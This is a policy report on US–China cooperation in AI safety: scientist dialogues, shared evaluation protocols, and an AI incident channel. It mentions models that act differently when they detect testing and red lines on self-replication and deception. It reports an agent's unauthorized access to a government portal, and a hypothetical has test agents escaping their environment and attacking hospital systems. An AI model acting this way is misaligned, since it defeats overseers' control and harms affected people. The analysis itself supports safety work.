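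Chinese AI institutions are closer to the state than their Western counterparts. University presidents are generally party officials, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a body under the industry ministry, belongs to the association. According to China Focus, this leaves Western researchers with the practical question of whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or delivering the government's message.

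One way to judge independence is to look for statements that went against national or commercial interests. In London, Yao, Zhang and the other signatories asked governments and developers to test powerful models before release and to delay them if necessary. They thought such delays especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because nobody can recall them. That policy could be costly for Chinese companies, which include many of the leading developers of open-weight models. Fu, by contrast, argued in 2025 that open models make problems easier to detect. Her view suits those companies, though many Western researchers share it.

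Yao has also been blunt with Chinese audiences. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he warned that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". This went well beyond the official line, but it was not a criticism of the government. Telling foreigners about an accident that Beijing wanted to hide would be much harder.

Verification could make the participants' sincerity less important. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong from Tsinghua, proposes that scientists jointly decide which capabilities need tests and what evidence developers should provide, without revealing trade secrets. Such tests could settle whether a model can copy itself, but they would help less in judging how likely a catastrophe is, because no single experiment can check that.

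American and other Western participants face their own pressures. China Focus reports that private foundations committed to AI safety pay for most unofficial talks between the two countries. One of its examples is the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue and whose president signed the statement. Donors can affect a text without dictating it if they mostly support people who already share their concerns. The Safe AI Forum accepts no money from AI companies, but company staff still take part. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Shanghai signatories included an Anthropic researcher, an adviser to xAI, a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun and two CAICT staff.

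American and Chinese researchers face unequal pressure not to dissent. An American researcher who contradicts an employer may lose a job or a grant, while a Chinese researcher who contradicts the government may also lose permission to travel. Casper and Mindermann state that contributors to the Singapore Consensus speak as individuals. This protects their employers from being held to the text, but it isn't evidence of how free contributors felt to object.

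### Following the red lines toward policy

The Beijing red lines are specific enough to trace in later work. On the second day of that dialogue, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organizers. At its launch in 2025, the Chinese association called for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and on early warning thresholds for dangerous systems. That July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines on several of the same subjects, including self-replication, cyberattacks and deception. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models for signs of approaching those lines. Both organizations are connected to the dialogues through people who signed the statements, as two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the one in Venice and Concordia AI's founder signed the one in Shanghai.

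The link to the government is much weaker. Zhang has said that many governments, including China's, used the dialogue statements as references for policy, but he gave no example in his published remark. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". According to Concordia AI, the scientist who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, who is not listed among the signatories of the first four dialogues.

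MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi spoke in July 2026 of the need to prevent loss of control. MIRI, an American research group that wants international limits on AI, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists hosted at Stanford, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. It is unclear whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term, because a party journal had just used a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment. The 2021 ethical norms had already required human control of AI two years before the first dialogue, so similar wording cannot prove that the dialogues had any effect.

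In China, the influence of these ties can be clearly traced only as far as a voluntary framework from a state-backed laboratory. Chinese companies have also made safety commitments, but the 2025 revision of those commitments did not define which frontier risks it covered. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed a separate set of international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

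There is less evidence of contact with the American government. None of the five dialogues took place in the United States, and the organizers describe no meeting with serving American officials like those in Beijing and Shanghai. In September 2025 more than 200 political leaders, scientists and other experts, including Hinton, asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

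Dialogue participants did reach one American politician directly. On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held an event on Capitol Hill with Tegmark and another AI researcher, David Krueger, while Xue and Zeng joined by video. Wong (2026) notes in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that two weeks later President Trump said he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on "guardrails". Wong does not connect the president's remark to the event. Access is the condition for expert influence that the dialogues have met least evenly. They have reached senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but their only documented access in Washington is to a senator.

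### Could a neutral host replace personal ties?

Singapore has working relationships with both countries. In 2024, it and the United States were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China. It has also worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on testing AI systems for weaknesses. Its government provided much of the secretariat for the 2026 meeting, so the process does not depend on a few professors finding time and money.

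This arrangement drew in more companies than the International AI Safety Report's review did. Contributors came from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Two months earlier, the NeurIPS handbook had appeared to exclude Huawei, among other companies. Singapore also made agreement easier by limiting the subject to technical research and leaving out policy. The drawback was that participants did not have to settle what governments should forbid.

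Personal ties still played a large part in the meeting. Nine of the 14 steering committee members had taken part in the International Dialogues, including all four original conveners. Singapore officially hosted this network and widened it. It is unknown whether Singapore could have assembled such a group without these ties, but a permanent secretariat should make the network less dependent on individual brokers such as Yao, the best-connected of them, who turns 80 in December 2026.

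A host government cannot solve every problem of access. Researchers at Chinese companies may still need Beijing's approval to fly to Singapore. The 2026 contributors included staff of CAICT and of official institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but nobody representing an American government agency.

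## Could they help the two countries agree on how AI systems are tested?

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 agreed that no AI system should copy itself without human approval. Enforcing this rule requires testing whether a system can copy itself, and two careful testers may get very different results from the same system. An evaluation protocol limits these differences by fixing the procedure in advance. With a common protocol, American and Chinese officials could interpret each other's results even if each country tested only its own systems.

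### What a protocol has to settle

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside organizations that test AI models. The network's ten members, which include the United States but not China, advise testers to define what they want to measure before they choose tasks. The table shows the decisions that follow, using the example of a test of whether a model could help someone break into a company's computers.

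| Part of the protocol | What testers decide | How two institutes could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might cause the harm, and how | An unskilled criminal, or a team of experts |
| Tasks | Which problems stand in for the real danger | Textbook exercises, or a copy of a working network |
| Tools | What software and internet access the model gets | Text only, or freedom to run programs |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets at each task | One, or ten |
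| Scoring | What counts as success, and who judges it | A complete break-in, or credit for partial progress |
| Reporting | What the institute publishes | One average, or the result of every attempt |

The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of completing a task on any one attempt. It has a 70 percent chance of failing once and, if the attempts are independent, a 49 percent chance of failing twice. Its chance of at least one success in two attempts is therefore

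1 − 0.7² = 0.51, or 51 percent.

With five attempts the figure is 83 percent. If both countries required extra safeguards for any model that scored 50 percent or more, an institute that allowed one attempt would clear this model and an institute that allowed two would not, even though neither had made a mistake.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can often try again after a failure, but someone following a model's instructions for a dangerous chemical process may get only one try.

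Converting one institute's score into the other's is harder than the formula suggests. Suppose the 30 percent is an average over 100 tasks. If the model has a 30 percent chance on each task, a second attempt raises its score to 51 percent. If it always solves the same 30 tasks and never solves the other 70, a second attempt adds nothing. If it has a 60 percent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, the score rises to 42 percent. All three models would have the same published average, so readers need the results of repeated attempts at each task to convert the score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the network's Canadian member, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result, which here would mean more than the average.

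Identical procedures are not always fair either. The network wants testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but accepts that they may need different prompts for different models. A prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. To find out the most a model can do, testers therefore adjust its prompts and settings, which they call capability elicitation. A team that spends a week on this will probably report more of a model's dangerous abilities than a team that spends an afternoon, so a protocol has to set the amount of effort or at least require teams to record it.

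The guide covers only automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It leaves out deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps human users, and most of the problems specific to testing AI agents. These omitted areas are the most relevant to weapons and loss of control. Even countries that cooperate closely have so far written common guidance mainly for the easier parts of testing.

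### How much the two countries agree on paper

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 official and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they collected in April 2024. Researchers read the documents line by line in their original languages and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

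They found strong overlap on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. Overlap was moderate on concern about dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information about AI systems.

Both governments wanted standard methods for evaluating AI systems, but they tested for different things. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked for assessments of whether models could help people make weapons. The closest Chinese equivalent, a set of tests by CAICT, included hazardous chemicals, but as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

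Because of this difference, the same model could appear safe in one report and dangerous in another. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents does well on a test of forbidden content. But a tester who wants to know what the model could teach a terrorist rewords the questions until it answers.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese ones, so some apparent national differences may be differences between officials and companies. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how consistently different readers marked the same text. They also relied heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Chinese policy has also changed since they collected their documents, with more emphasis now on weapons and loss of control.

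Their recommendations divide testing between two kinds of talks. Governments would discuss national security tests, including which dangers to test for and what results should cause alarm. Standards bodies would keep to the safety of commercial products, where both countries want reliable systems and their companies sell to many of the same customers.

### Which kinds of joint work are risky?

Working together on a topic can be risky even when both countries agree on it. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical cooperation. Verification means checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power its developer used. Protocols are written rules and good practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software, and evaluations are the tests themselves. They considered whether cooperation in each area could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a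 rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
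| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They concluded that verification and protocols were the easier areas, but did not advise against working on the other two. Protocols came out best because they mostly record what all parties already know, and nobody needs access to a rival's system to write them. Verification is riskier because an inspector could learn about a data center's security, or a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built checking device.

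The ratings are the researchers' own judgments and cover only the risks of cooperation. Writing down what everyone already knows may be safe partly because it adds little. The paper also uses "protocols" mainly for general rules, such as company safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident. A procedure for testing whether a model can design a virus would fall partly under protocols and partly under evaluations. A general version would be safe to share, but it would become more useful and more sensitive as testers added detail.

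The two papers give compatible advice, though they are not independent, because Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a lead author of both. Ordinary product tests could go to standards bodies fairly soon, while tests involving weapons would need governments to decide what each side may reveal.

### Where a protocol would have to go

In Washington, a common protocol would need the support of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. Five leading developers have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models. The agreements with three of them, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI,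 include tests before release, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

All these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluation reports. An executive order that month created a separate process for testing whether models are dangerous in cyberattacks. Because that process is classified, American officials can hardly offer its tests to China.

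China's counterpart for writing rules is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. In September 2025 it issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. Asia Society calls the framework the closest thing China has to an official list of the dangers of advanced AI. China's internet regulator can require developers to submit security assessments, but much of the testing expertise is in bodies such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another such body, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make its participation awkward.

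Both countries therefore have people who know how to test models and people who can impose rules, but the two groups mostly work in different institutions. The table lists places where the two countries could bring a draft.

| Venue | Advantage | Drawback | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies | Every participating country has an equal vote | Slow; usually revises standards every five years | Active in ISO and IEC work |
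| International Telecommunication Union | Belongs to the United Nations | Some major American companies have left | Active |
| Network of national AI institutes | Members include governments that test advanced models | Ten members only | Not a member |
| Official US–China AI dialogue, agreed in September 2026 | Backing of both presidents | No settled pair of testing institutions | Equal partner |

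In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) considered whether AI institutes in the United States and China could write standards together, with or without America's allies. Fort thought such a group would have ample expertise and could move faster than ISO, but that it would be best suited to management procedures, such as plans for responding to an accident. For testing and measurement, Fort preferred a group of like-minded countries because they would more easily agree on how much danger is acceptable.

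That is a good reason to leave pass marks out of a US–China protocol, but a weaker reason to leave out the other testing rules. Two governments can count attempts and score answers in the same way while disagreeing about whether a score of 50 percent is too dangerous. Each would then set its own limit and could still understand the other's results.

Some Americans see standards as an area of competition. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) linked to American technological dominance. FDD is a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. This view has some basis, because governments and companies do use standards to favor their own products. Bucknall and colleagues point out that trade rules requiring countries to use international standards can help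 China make foreign companies operating there follow standards that Chinese companies wrote. But they consider such misuse the exception, and the most influential standards bodies still work well.

### What people with ties in both countries could add

Bilingual researchers already help compare the two countries' rules. The passage-by-passage study of 44 documents depended on people who could read both languages, and an American and a Chinese institution have jointly published a glossary of AI terms. But China Focus observes that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into NIST's work. It proposes official liaisons between the experts in unofficial talks and the staff of NIST and TC260.

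Someone who has worked in laboratories in both countries may also know their unwritten habits. One team might restart a test after a software crash while the other counts the crash as a failure, or one grader might accept a half-finished answer. That person would also know to ask whether a model "passed" because it could not answer a dangerous question or because it refused to. Translation can also make a task easier or harder, and a researcher who reads both versions and understands the subject could catch this before anyone mistook it for a difference between models.

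The most useful contribution might be to repeat a test. An American institute could publish a harmless test along with its scores for a Chinese model that anyone can download. A Chinese institute could then run the same test on the same model without having to request access. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the two teams could compare their records attempt by attempt until they found the cause. Former colleagues would probably find it easier than strangers to show each other sloppy notes and mistakes. People who have written safety papers together have practice in similar work, though none of the studies of diaspora ties has measured whether they are better at reconciling test results.

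Officials might still ignore the results. According to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026, even at international meetings both attended. The organization expects any official talks to depend on Chinese experts such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi for technical knowledge and trust, although none of them has authority to negotiate. On the American side, many of the people with both testing experience and ties to China work for companies, which may not let them describe their methods.

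### Have American and Chinese institutes tested a model together?

The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and the international network of such institutes ran a trial exercise that year with British and Singaporean software. Neither Asia Society nor Bucknall and colleagues, who surveyed cooperation between the United States and China, describe a similar exercise by an American and a Chinese institute, or a case in which one deliberately repeated the other's test. Individual researchers may have done either without publicity.

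NIST reports that CAISI has evaluated several DeepSeek models, but this is different from testing models jointly with China. Chinese readers could easily see an American agency's verdict on a Chinese company as a move in the competition between the two countries, even if the test was good.

The nearest precedent is in military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes a Track 2 dialogue in which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years agreeing on 22 practices. These include collecting data in conditions close to real operations, looking for errors that could be catastrophic, and continuing to test after a system enters service. The experts also wanted governments to share lessons and publish parts of their testing methods.

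Any agreement between them on testing weapons is notable. But the 22 practices do not specify common tasks, a number of attempts or a scoring method, so they would not make two armed forces' results comparable. The text also does not commit any government to the practices.

The two countries may discuss testing further. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University writes that unofficial talks already cover terminology and loss of control, and calls for joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. At an October 2026 event in Washington, the former negotiator James Andrew Lewis said that standards and guidelines were a more realistic subject than arms control (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026). He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently, and had too little data, to negotiate limits on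 AI as they would on weapons.

### Would sharing a test give too much away?

Testing a model can also help in building one, because testers who look for the most a model can do may discover ways to improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This made models much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A team could learn a similar technique from a foreign partner. Anyone trying to create a dangerous ability can also use a precise measure of it to track their progress.

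The test questions can be hazardous as well. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more infectious, an expert has to write down what correct help would look like. Joint testing could also expose the model or the computers that run the test, because visitors might need special access to them. Visitors could misuse that access, though Bucknall and colleagues think they would be unlikely to go completely undetected.

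Two governments can avoid much of this danger by sharing the test procedure but not the sensitive material. The shared protocol would specify the threat, the kinds of tools allowed, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the form of the report. Each country would write its own hazardous questions and use them to test its own models. Neither would hand over its models, their weights (the trained numbers that make them work) or any dangerous questions. Keeping the questions private also makes a test more accurate, because a model trained on them will score too high.

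Officials would still not know whether the two sets of questions were equally hard. To find out, each institute could run its private set on the same freely downloadable model and share only the score. If the model got 30 percent on one set and 60 percent on the other, officials would know not to compare results from the two sets directly.

Elicitation is harder to handle this way. A protocol could give each team 40 hours to improve its prompts without making it disclose them, but a more skillful team would achieve more in that time. Neither government could be sure that the other had reported its scores honestly. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments in which an outsider can test a model without revealing the test data. These might eventually let each side check the other's results, but both would first have to trust the equipment.

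Asia Society describes how easily requests for access to AI systems cause suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, which people in Washington may hear as a demand for American technology. A first joint exercise would therefore do better to avoid both secret systems and dangerous knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing how often models produce false or biased statements.

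At the October event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on a subject closer to the fear of losing control, models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Such a model could pass any protocol the two countries wrote, so both have reason to want better ways of detecting this behavior. Researchers could begin with freely available models and harmless tasks, such as following a rule about which files to open, and compare how each model behaved with and without clues that it was being tested.

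## Could they help in an AI crisis?

Governments can spend months negotiating a testing protocol, but if an AI system causes damage across a border, officials may have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. They will want an answer from someone on the other side. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel for such emergencies. Researchers with ties in both countries might help officials interpret messages sent through the channel, though they could not replace it.

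### The official talks since 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, where American technical experts met Chinese diplomats. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the meeting "shambolic" in the podcast transcript *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026). He blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations about the agenda and likely results. Someone who knew both bureaucracies might have noticed the mismatch beforehand.

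Later in 2024 the US and China agreed that it was important to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this agreement, but adds that the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments, but gave no details of what it would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrow aim, stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors such as terrorists. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a broader one before the summit, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Bessent expected talks within four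 to eight weeks. Ten weeks after the summit, the Foreign Ministry was still saying it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

The United States proposed the incident channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion. On September 24, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, though it was only the first under Trump. Xi Jinping was by then in Washington for a state visit, which ended with agreement on both the dialogue and the channel.

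On November 10 Bessent told a gala in New York that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel so that either country could promptly report serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same speech for China's state news agency in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, and mentioned the dialogue but not the channel.

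The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, emphasizes the distance between the two leaders. According to Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), Bessent later told CNBC that both leaders had agreed AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua's account does not mention any such agreement, the incident channel, or the round of the dialogue due that month.

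### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own text in September. The American wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news article that quotes the White House. The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Point | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
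|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are very close apart from their term for AI. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

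Neither version defines an incident. Bessent's phrase about serious incidents involving a country's models would surely cover an AI agent that shut down a foreign power station, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that broke into a foreign computer without doing damage, a model that copied itself inside its developer's network, or the theft of a model by criminals. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

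In mid-November, Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, and neither government's published account of the talks shows that anyone has used it. Even if the channel is working, one side may not answer. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense chiefs.

The two governments may also be confused about which line to use. China's Foreign Ministry announced in the same September text that the two armed forces would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If AI agents disrupted a port that also served a navy, one government might treat it as an AI incident and the other as a military matter, and each might wait for a message on a different line.

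### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, five years before the two governments began discussing AI risk. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, says in the Brookings transcript that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust. Both countries worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and about AI drawing them into a conflict neither wants.

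Edelman argues that such talks are useful because officials seldom have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Private experts can work out an idea in detail, and governments can adopt it or deny any connection with it. Hass, who also takes part, says some meetings seemed to achieve nothing while others brought sudden progress.

Edelman's Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In May 2026 Xiao warned that a country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. According to aisafetychina, Xiao's proposals include talks on terminology, a way to communicate about AI incidents, and joint or parallel scenario exercises. The two governments agreed to an incident channel four months later. The timing doesn't show that the dialogue produced the channel, since other Chinese scholars were recommending similar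 measures and the US Treasury made the formal proposal.

The dialogue has also produced a bilingual glossary of AI terms, which China Focus wants to connect with NIST's work. The September texts show why a glossary might matter in an emergency. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while most AI researchers use the term for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An American official might urgently report a "serious SI incident" after an ordinary AI agent breaks into a hospital's website. A Chinese scientist called in to interpret the message might conclude that the Americans had lost control of something far more powerful than any known system, and advise disconnecting whole networks.

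Translating from Chinese into English can also cause misunderstandings, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who reads that China has had an AI "security incident" will probably think of an intruder, although the Chinese author may have meant a malfunction. A bilingual researcher would ask which the author meant. A glossary can prevent such mistakes only if the people writing and reading the messages use it.

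### A hypothetical accident

The following case is invented, though parts of it have precedents. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

An American company is testing how well several hundred AI agents can find security flaws. Some get out of the test environment, rent computers in a third country and break into the appointment systems of hospitals in a Chinese city. It is Saturday morning in China and Friday evening in California. One of the company's engineers earned a doctorate alongside a researcher who now works at a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, and the two have written papers together.

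**Detection.** The hospitals notice first, because patients' appointments are disappearing. Chinese authorities can order the hospitals to hand over their computer logs and can disconnect the affected systems. Officials ask the researcher in Shanghai for help, and she or he sees hundreds of programs trying slightly different methods and leaving notes for one another. The two former classmates once studied AI agents that behaved similarly, so the researcher suggests that officials look for an AI developer as well as hackers.

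**Attribution.** Officials now have to decide whether they are facing an American government operation, a criminal group or an accident. They can compare the logs with secret intelligence and ask foreign governments to seize the rented computers. The engineer, who has realized what happened, could tell the researcher that it was an accident. That would be of limited help, because even an honest engineer could be wrong, and would probably not know if an American agency were using the company's test as cover.

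Suppose Chinese analysts start out thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. They estimate that the engineer would call it an accident 90 percent of the time if it was one, and 60 percent of the time if it was an attack that the agency had hidden from the company. After hearing from the engineer, they should put the probability of an accident at

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6, or 60 percent.

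The company's records of the test would be stronger evidence if they were hard to forge. Suppose analysts would expect to see such records 90 percent of the time after an accident but only 10 percent of the time after an attack. If they saw the records, the same calculation would give a 90 percent probability of an accident. The engineer could therefore help more by explaining how to check the records than by vouching for the company.

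Politics could make people distrust even true explanations. Before the September summit, Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had treated a warning from an American AI executive as fearmongering meant to help the United States.

Only the American government can formally notify the Chinese government, and only Chinese officials can accept the notice for China. If the incident channel has a duty officer in each capital, the former classmates do not need to call each other. Each should alert their own side. The engineer can urge the company to report the escape to Washington immediately, and the researcher can tell officials in Beijing to expect a message and not to dismiss it as a trick.

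**Technical explanation.** The company, not the government, knows how the agents work. But as Edelman points out, companies usually have no seat in intergovernmental processes. If only diplomats were on the call, every technical question and answer would go through people who might not understand them. The two governments would need to authorize a call that included the company's staff.

The two researchers could help most here. The Chinese team needs to know which network addresses to block, which passwords the agents have stolen, and whether the remaining agents will restart any that someone switches off. A researcher can bluntly ask a former colleague whether the company has really counted all its agents, which a diplomat might hesitate to ask or might not think of.

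**Reassurance.** The American government has to state that it did not order the break-in and promise that the company will stop the agents and keep the evidence. It may also have to offer compensation. Only China's leaders can promise not to retaliate. The researcher in Shanghai can tell them whether the American explanation fits the logs and whether the attacks have stopped. Chinese officials are more likely to believe their own expert than an American.

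If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory and disrupted American hospitals, the same steps would apply, but informal contact would be harder. Officials in Beijing might classify the accident before anyone outside China heard of it, and a Chinese engineer who already needed permission to travel would have a lot to lose by speaking.

### What could go wrong with an informal call

A private expert has no authority to speak for a state. That is useful in ordinary Track 2 talks but a serious weakness in an emergency, because the recipient of a message urgently needs to know whether the sender's government backs it.

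A government could also mistake an unofficial message for an official offer. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, known as Alexander Fomin, discussed terms for ending the standoff with John Scali, an American television reporter. The White House took the terms as an offer from the Soviet leadership, but historians who later examined Soviet records found no sign that Moscow had authorized it. The terms were close to what the leaders eventually accepted. In another crisis, an unauthorized offer could lead a government to make a concession and get nothing in return, or to wait for the other side to keep a promise it had never made.

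Many AI researchers in China work for institutions that answer to the state, so an American who hears from one of them may assume the government approved the message, even if it was only a worried call to a friend. Chinese officials might make the same assumption about an American scientist who advises the US government.

The person who calls may also be breaking the law or an employment contract. An American engineer who describes a model's design could disclose trade secrets or information that falls under export controls. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorized Americans to negotiate with a foreign government over a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have charged only two people under it and convicted neither, so it is a smaller danger than the others, but it would probably worry a company's lawyers. A Chinese researcher could be accused of leaking state secrets.

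Good intentions might not protect the caller afterward. Wen Ho Lee's unreported hotel-room conversation later added to suspicion of him. An investigator who discovered an unrecorded call to Shanghai on the night of an AI accident might suspect the engineer of sharing secrets, or even of helping to cause the accident. After the China Initiative, researchers with family in China would have particular reason to fear this, and some would sensibly stay silent.

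Informal messages can be slow or false, too. The colleague may be asleep, have changed jobs, or tell a superior who does not pass the warning on. Someone could use AI to imitate a colleague's voice. Well-meaning researchers might also send explanations that differ from one another and from the official one. Officials would then have to work out which was right while the agents were still running.

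### Safeguards to agree in advance

The two governments could reduce most of these risks by deciding before an emergency who may speak, about what, and in what form.

| Safeguard | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts whom both governments name in advance | Gives known specialists permission to explain technical facts | Officials may choose loyal people over knowledgeable ones |
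| Contacts between institutions, with staff always on duty | Keeps the link alive when individuals move or retire | Takes money, and each country must choose an institution |
| Agreed message format in both languages | Reduces mistranslation and shows whether a message is official | A form cannot make the sender honest |
| Call-back codes | Exposes impostors | People forget codes they never practice |
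| Written legal protection for authorized calls | Makes experts more willing to help | Would not cover private calls outside the channel |
| Regular exercises | Shows whether anyone answers and understands | Might reveal how each government reacts to a crisis |

Scientists with ties in both countries are obvious candidates for a list of experts, but they may also be the ones security agencies are least willing to clear. The governments could reduce that reluctance by keeping a record of each conversation and having at least two experts from each side on every call. These measures would make frank conversation harder but would protect the experts from later accusations.

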